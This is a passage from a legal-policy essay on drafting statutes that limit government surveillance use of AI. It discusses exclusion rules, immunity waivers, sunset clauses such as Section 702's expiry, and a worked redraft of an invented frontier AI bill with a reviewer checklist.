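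*Illinois v. Krull* (1987) matters most to a drafter. An Illinois statute let officials inspect the premises of licensed vehicle and scrap dealers without a warrant. A Chicago detective used it to inspect a wrecking yard and found stolen cars, and a federal court struck it down the next day. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the good-faith exception also covers reasonable reliance on a statute. Justice O'Connor objected in dissent that the ruling gives legislatures a grace period for unconstitutional search laws.

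The ruling in *Carpenter* did not help Timothy Carpenter. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2019 because FBI agents had reasonably relied on the Stored Communications Act, which let them get his location records without probable cause.

A vague AI statute could protect police in the same way. Suppose a state lets police use AI to analyze "relevant" records, and a court later strikes the provision down. Prosecutors could still use evidence from every search made before the ruling by arguing that officers had relied on the statute.

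The majority in *Krull* suggested that the answer might be different for an officer who exceeds a statute's limits by mistake but in good faith. Precise limits therefore restrict searches and can also make searches outside those limits harder to excuse. If an exception lets only the State Police search, and only for a named abducted child, a sheriff looking for a car thief cannot easily claim to have relied on it.

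Legislators can also write their own exclusion rule:

> If a public body uses an AI model without an approval this Part requires, no court may admit evidence obtained through that use, or evidence derived from it, against the person identified or profiled. This applies even if an official reasonably believed the use was lawful.

The last sentence is needed because the Wiretap Act's exclusion rule does not mention a good-faith exception, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether one applies.

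Exclusion can have terrible consequences, as when rape convictions were reversed in *Jones*, the Washington, D.C., simulator case. Supporters of exclusion can reply that police could have applied for a warrant and that nothing else reliably makes them do so. I find that persuasive when officers skipped the approval, but much less so when they had approval and filed a log late, so the clause above covers only missing approval. Exclusion also protects only people the state prosecutes, and an agency that wants a list of protesters may never prosecute anyone.

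### A right to sue that survives the defenses

Someone who never faces trial has to bring a civil claim to get a remedy, but qualified immunity defeats many claims when no earlier case has settled the law. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a judge may dismiss a case on that ground without deciding whether the conduct was legal, so the next official to use the same tool can raise the same defense. The defense has so far failed for the Kentucky detective who relied on a facial recognition match, but it might succeed when the error is less obvious than an arrest.

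Legislators can avoid the problem of qualified immunity by creating a claim against the agency instead of the officer. In 2021, New Mexico did this for violations of its state constitution and ruled out qualified immunity as a defense. Fixed damages also help, because few people can put a dollar amount on the harm from a secret profile.

The drafter also has to require notice to people the government monitors and clearly waive the government's immunity from their claims. The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, learned that the government had monitored its calls when officials gave it a classified document by mistake. A trial judge awarded two of its lawyers $20,400 each under FISA. In 2012 an appeals court reversed the award because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such claims.

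In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages for the false flag in federal court because the company had not sent their reports to anyone during the relevant period. A person whom a government agency secretly mislabels could face the same obstacle. State courts may follow looser standing rules, so a state law should expressly let people sue there.

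> A person whom a public body identifies or profiles in breach of this Part may sue that body in state court for the greater of $5,000 or actual loss, plus legal costs. The state waives its immunity from this claim, and qualified immunity is not a defense.

### Approval and publication in American cities

In a trial, a court examines what police have already done to one person. Fidler wants city councils or outside local agencies to set surveillance rules in advance, because they can consider a whole program and the contracts behind it. Fidler reviewed the local laws then in force and found early signs of promise, but later experience has been more mixed.

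New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool and requires the city's inspector general for the police to audit compliance. It does not give the City Council a vote on whether police may use a tool. The first audit, in November 2022, found that the department had largely met the act's literal requirements. But the department had put several technologies under one policy and repeated general language across many policies, which made it hard to tell what any one tool did. The act gave the public documents it would not otherwise have had, but the inspector general could only recommend improvements.

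California has required police to publish policies on license plate readers since 2016. When the state auditor checked four agencies in 2020, Los Angeles had no policy and the other three had incomplete ones. Los Angeles was storing 320 million images, 99.9% of which showed vehicles that were not on any police list when the cameras recorded them. The law let people sue if a violation harmed them, but drivers had little chance of finding out about a violation.

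San Francisco's ordinance goes further and requires the Board of Supervisors to approve surveillance technology. During protests in 2020, police got live access to a business district's camera network without asking the board. Three protesters sued, but a trial judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had used the network briefly at the 2019 Pride parade, and the ordinance let departments keep using existing technology until the board considered it. A drafter who needs such a transition rule should make agencies list their existing tools and uses by a set date, and forbid any they leave off.

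Local approval can still be useful, but a duty to publish seems to need an automatic penalty. A frontier AI bill could suspend an agency's approval on the day its annual report becomes overdue and restore it only when the report is published. This would give the agency a strong reason to finish the report.

### When an expiry date forces a decision

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act shows that a date alone is not enough. Congress renewed it twice while the bulk collection of phone records was still secret. By the next deadline, in June 2015, the program was public. Senate leaders wanted a simple extension, but the power lapsed and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a day later. The broader version of section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not restored it.

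Section 702 was easier to renew until this year. Congress renewed it without changes in 2012. In 2018 it added a warrant requirement for a narrow group of FBI searches in criminal cases. In 2024 the House rejected a broader warrant requirement on a 212–212 tie, and Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) describes months of temporary postponements before the law expired in 2026. The dispute over warrants had become tied to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). The House rejected a further extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day.

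EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blames Republican leaders for refusing floor votes on reform. The government has a substantial case for renewal, since it reports that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Collection did not stop when the law expired, however. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can probably continue until March 2027. Some transition is reasonable because an abrupt end could cut off the monitoring of a real threat, but nine months removes much of the pressure that a deadline should create.

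Congress is also debating renewal without the court's latest opinion. In April, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for it to be published within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Members do have public counts, which show that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. These figures help people judge the 2024 changes, but they cannot show how many of the remaining searches were justified.

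What happens after expiry depends on the default rule. Without Section 702, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target under the rest of FISA, because that law is still the exclusive procedure. If a state merely let its AI rules expire, police with general powers would be free to do whatever the rules had restricted, as California's police were when the state's moratorium on facial recognition ended. The expiry date therefore belongs on the permission, and the prohibition should be permanent:

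> The power in section 4 ends on 31 December 2029, and no approval under it lasts more than 30 days after that date. The prohibition in section 3 does not expire. At least six months before the power ends, the attorney general must publish every court ruling and official legal opinion that interprets it. Only a judge may approve redactions.

Legislators can still renew the power without a proper debate. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to add Section 702 to the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority takes office, which would probably reform the program. The matter was unresolved in late November. The president could also bypass Congress with an executive order authorizing surveillance, which two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration in June to draft to fill the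 gap if necessary. A president who signed one would be claiming a power that Congress had just allowed to expire.

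## A worked redraft of a frontier AI bill

Agency lawyers read a bill as a whole, and can combine a loose word in one clause with a gap in another. The bill below is invented, and so are the office it creates and the department whose lawyer reads it. It is a federal bill that sets up an AI safety office in the Commerce Department:

- **Clause A.** This Act covers AI models trained using more than 10^26 operations.
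- **Clause B.** Government evaluators may access covered models and their usage logs.
- **Clause C.** The Office may share information with other agencies, consistent with law.
- **Clause D.** National security systems are exempt.
- **Clause E.** Approval of a model permits its deployment for any lawful purpose.

The sponsors were thinking about AI companies and wanted to prevent disasters.

### The memo

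Suppose the bill becomes law, and a department that employs both police and immigration officers asks its lawyer what it can now do. The lawyer finds six ways to read the bill. I count the bill as blocking a reading only if its own text rules that reading out, without help from another law or a sympathetic judge.

1. **Search the usage logs for criminal leads.** Clause B allows "access" and gives no purpose, so the lawyer argues that evaluators may read the logs for any reason. The best reply is constitutional. Conversations with a model resemble emails, which *Chatrie* suggested deserve protection, so the government should need a warrant. That could well win in court, but the bill does not block the search.

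2. **Pass the leads to police or immigration officers.** The lawyer reads "consistent with law" as "unless a law forbids it". The Privacy Act is the obvious obstacle, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most people whom immigration officers want to find. The best reply is that a federal agency needs a law that permits what it does, so the phrase must mean "where another law allows sharing". Either meaning fits the words, so the bill does not block this reading.

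3. **Label a police system a security system.** The department uses a face-matching tool partly to look for terrorists. It calls the tool a "national security system", and clause D then frees it from evaluation and approval. Against this, federal information security law already defines the term narrowly, to cover such things as intelligence work, code-making and military command. A judge would probably borrow that definition, but the bill does not adopt it, so the reading is open.

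4. **Treat approval as the legal basis for face searches.** The department has no statute that mentions searching faces. Clause E permits deployment for "any lawful purpose", and no statute forbids the searches, so the lawyer concludes that Congress has now allowed them. This is the weakest argument in the memo. "Lawful" assumes that some other law already makes the purpose lawful, and a careful judge would probably see that. But the clause doesn't rule the argument out, and the department could rely on it for years before any judge sees it.

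5. **Run a smaller model outside every limit.** The lawyer needs only the number in clause A. A model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations is outside the Act, and so is a small model trained on a larger one's answers. The best reply is that being outside the Act gives the department no new power. That is true, but if the department can find some power in an older statute, the Act does nothing to restrain it.

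6. **Have a contractor operate the tool.** The bill mentions evaluators and agencies but no one who works for them, so the lawyer suggests that a data company run the face searches and send over the names. The Constitution generally binds a company acting for the government, and the Privacy Act covers contractors who run an agency's records system. Neither clearly covers a company that searches its own database and sells the answers. The bill has nothing on the subject.

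The original bill therefore blocks none of the six.

### The redraft

The redraft starts from the checklist of risky passages and the choice of a default rule. It then adds clauses that deny implied authority, definitions with closed exceptions, and remedies.

**Clause A**

> The duties of developers under this Act apply to a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting any further training. Clause F applies to every AI model.

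The threshold still determines which companies have duties, but the law's restrictions on government use no longer depend on it, because the new clause F covers every model.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives shows why rules for companies and limits on police need separate definitions. The bill counts further training toward its threshold, which officials can raise by regulation but never lower. Raising it spares small companies as computing gets cheaper, but a limit on police that used the same definition would cover less each time the threshold rose.

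The same text's definition of a frontier developer also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered. A judge would probably work out that the drafters meant the twelfth definition. But a broken reference in a limit on government power gives a lawyer one more way to contest the limit, so the redraft puts the rule about government use in clause F itself.

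**Clause B**

> The Office's evaluators may test a covered model only to measure catastrophic risk, and only on the developer's systems. They may not keep a copy of the model. They may read usage logs only after the developer has removed anything that identifies a user. If an incident has caused serious harm, a judge may let them see an account's full logs if there is probable cause to believe that its user contributed to the harm. No one may work as an evaluator while working for a police, immigration or intelligence agency.

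The redraft limits evaluators to a stated purpose and lets them see names only with a judge's approval. Removing identities does not always work, because people tell chatbots where they live and work, but evaluators may not use those details for any other purpose.

The ban on copies responds to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would let the Secretary of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights. The bill sets no limit on what the government may later do with them. Its program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not require anyone to return or delete the weights. An agency that holds the weights can run the model without a contract or the developer's safeguards.

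The ban would interfere with the classified testing that Hawley and Blumenthal want, because evaluators can't type secret questions about weapons into a company's computers. If Congress needs that kind of test, it could let one named laboratory hold a copy of the model and require the laboratory to delete it afterwards.

**Clause C**

> The Office may use information it obtains under this Act only to reduce catastrophic risk from AI models or to enforce this Act against a developer. It may share the information with another agency only to reduce that risk, and only after removing whatever identifies a user. The receiving agency may not use the information for anything else or pass it on, and must delete it within a year.

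Congress has already written much of this for cybersecurity. A section of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, lets agencies use companies' reports of cyber incidents "solely for" a list of purposes. "Solely" failed as a limit in the 1994 law on phone tracking because it described the authority behind a request. In this section it applies to the uses themselves, so any use not on the list breaks the rule. Agencies must also act consistently with other federal law, in addition to keeping to the list, whereas "consistent with law" was the only limit in the invented bill.

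Removing personal details before sharing also has a precedent in Department of Homeland Security guidelines, which tell agencies to strip unrelated personal information from cyber threat reports. But they require this only if the agency "knows at the time of sharing" that the information is personal. The redraft omits that condition because an official who doesn't check wouldn't have to remove anything.

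The 2015 law behind those guidelines also has a non-authorization clause. Under that clause, nothing in the law authorizes an agency to use shared information for a purpose the law does not permit, or changes any existing power to do so. But another provision says that nothing in the law affects "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". A lawyer would quote that provision to counter the non-authorization clause, so the redraft has no provision like it.

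Drafters should also be careful about copying the 2015 law's rule against using shared reports to regulate companies' lawful activities (U.S. Code, 2015). That rule suited a program that companies joined voluntarily, but an AI safety office needs to use developers' reports to enforce the law.

**Clause D**

> Evaluators may not inspect a national security system, as defined in section 3552 of title 44. An agency may not claim this exemption for a system that it also uses for police or immigration work. A claim lapses after 30 days unless an inspector general from another department confirms it. Clause F applies to national security systems.

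The borrowed definition and the outside check make a false label harder to keep. The last sentence matters more, because it limits the exemption to keeping evaluators out of secret systems. The label is therefore of almost no use to a department that wants to run face searches.

**Clause E**

> Approval allows a developer to release a covered model. It gives no public body power to use the model, and it is not evidence that any use is lawful.

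The original clause did not identify who could deploy the model, which let the department treat the approval as its own.

**Clause F (new)**

> 1. A federal body may not use an AI model to identify a person in the United States, or to infer or predict such a person's movements, associations, beliefs, health or conduct, unless a statute names that use and states that it is an exception to this clause. Such an exception lasts at most three years. This prohibition does not expire.
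> 2. An officer may use an AI model to search records about a named suspect whom specific facts already link to a crime. This does not allow the officer to scan other people to find the suspect.
> 3. The prohibition covers anyone who does these things for a federal body under any arrangement, paid or unpaid.
> 4. Nothing else in this Act authorizes what this clause forbids, and no duty, exemption or approval is evidence that Congress permits it.
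> 5. A federal body that breaks this clause must tell the person within 90 days, unless a judge postpones notice. The person may sue the body for the greater of $5,000 or actual loss, and the United States waives its immunity. No court may admit the resulting evidence against that person.
> 6. This Act does not weaken any state law that limits how a public body uses AI.

Clause F supplies the default rule that the original bill lacked: for the most intrusive uses, the answer is no until Congress approves.

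It binds only federal bodies because Congress has limited power to give direct orders to a state's police. City forces remain subject to state law, which paragraph 6 protects. The preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act would similarly preserve state rules on procurement and use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

### The six readings again

| Reading | Original | Redraft | Words that now decide it |
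|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs for criminal leads | Not blocked | Blocked | B: "only to measure catastrophic risk" |
| Pass leads to police or immigration | Not blocked | Blocked | C: "only to reduce that risk" |
| Label a police system a security system | Not blocked | Blocked | D: "police or immigration work" |
| Treat approval as a basis for face searches | Not blocked | Blocked | E: "gives no public body power" |
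| Run a smaller model | Not blocked | Blocked | A: "every AI model" |
| Use a contractor | Not blocked | Blocked | F: "under any arrangement" |

The original bill blocks none of the six arguments, and the redraft blocks all six. This overstates the redraft's strength, because it was written to block those arguments and a good lawyer would look for others.

Suppose an official mentions to a developer that the department values tips, and the developer then scans its own logs and sends over names. The official made no request, and there is no obvious arrangement. If the Stored Communications Act covers conversations with an AI model, it lets a company give police messages that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime (U.S. Code, 2010). A deliberate scan is hard to call inadvertent, but the department would not have done the scanning. I would not close this gap completely,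 because a company that finds a user planning a shooting should be able to call the police. A drafter could require agencies to publish the number of tips they receive from each developer, so that a sudden rise prompts questions.

### What the redraft delays

Suppose an evaluator reading anonymous logs finds a user asking how to place a bomb in a railway station the next morning. Under the original bill, the Office could have called the FBI at once. The redraft as it stands would prevent that. The evaluator doesn't know the user's name, a judge can unmask an account only after harm has occurred, and clause C forbids sharing anything that identifies a user. The developer could volunteer the name, since the U.S. Code allows disclosure without delay in an emergency involving danger of death, but the law doesn't require it to.

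People could die because of that gap, so clause C needs a closed exception:

> If information obtained under this Act shows a specific plan to kill or seriously injure people, a federal judge may let the Office's director get the user's name from the developer and give it, with the relevant messages, to the FBI. If the attack could happen within 72 hours, the director may act first but must apply to the judge within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the FBI must delete the information. The FBI may use it, or pass it to local police, only to stop that attack and prosecute its planners. This exception does not extend to any other crime, agency or purpose on the ground that it is similar or urgent.

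The director can now call the FBI immediately and apply to the judge afterwards. The cyber incident law lists a similar purpose, for specific threats of death, and the redraft adds a judge and a deadline. It still blocks the six readings, because a drug sale or an expired visa is not a plan to kill anyone. The exception also lets the Office act only on what it finds while testing, not search the logs for plots.

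Clause F would also shut down passport gates that compare a traveler's face with a photograph as soon as it took effect, because those gates identify people. The bill should therefore delay clause F for a year and require agencies to list their existing uses, so that Congress can approve the ones it wants by name. Agencies will still leave some harmless uses off the list, and travelers will wait in longer lines if Congress has not approved the gates by the end of the year.

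### What no wording prevents

A later Congress can repeal clause F, or put the words that override it into a defense bill the night before a vote.

Emergency powers are also hard to confine, because an administration can choose which one to cite. The July FRONTIER Act tries to confine them with emergency orders against dangerous models that would expire after 45 days, or 90 for a final order, and that would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could cite different grounds. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, it used powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that LawAI describes as potentially legally questionable. A president who wanted to use a model in a way that clause F forbids could likewise claim a constitutional power to protect the country.

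Secret interpretations of a law can defeat even careful wording for a while. Such interpretations kept the bulk collection of phone records going for years. A duty to publish legal opinions helps, but an agency can classify an opinion or avoid writing one.

Last, an executive may ignore the statute. Clause F lets people sue, but most would learn of a breach only if the agency that committed it sent them a notice. The White House can also work around an office that Congress has restrained. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. Developers that want government contracts have reason to cooperate with such requests, whatever limits a statute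 puts on the Office.

### Questions for reviewing any draft

**Power**

1. What could each public body do the day after the bill takes effect that it could not do the day before?
2. Which existing limits would disappear, including state limits on police?
3. If the bill does not mention a government use, may agencies go ahead? Did the sponsors choose that result?
4. Does approval cover a developer's release of a model, or could an agency present it as permission to use the model?

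**Information**

5. Who may read users' conversations, and for what purpose? Could they do the work without names?
6. Where can the information go next, and who must delete it?
7. Can the government keep a copy of the model, and what happens to the copy when the program ends?

**Wording**

8. Cross out "lawful", "appropriate", "relevant" and "consistent with law". What limit is left?
9. Where "solely", "primarily" or "exclusively" appears, could an agency escape by adding a second reason or a second source of authority?
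10. Do limits on government use depend on how much computing power a developer used? Does every cross-reference lead to the right place?
11. Could a contractor, another agency or a helpful company do what the bill forbids?

**Exceptions**

12. For each exception, who may act, for what purpose, with whose approval and until when?
13. Who outside the agency checks a claim that a system is for national security?
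14. Which emergencies worry the police, and does the bill deal with them now?

**Enforcement**

15. How would a person find out about a breach, and in which court could they sue?
16. When a power expires, does the prohibition remain?
17. What words would a later legislature have to use to override the limits?
18. Has a lawyer from outside the drafting team written the most aggressive memo the text allows?
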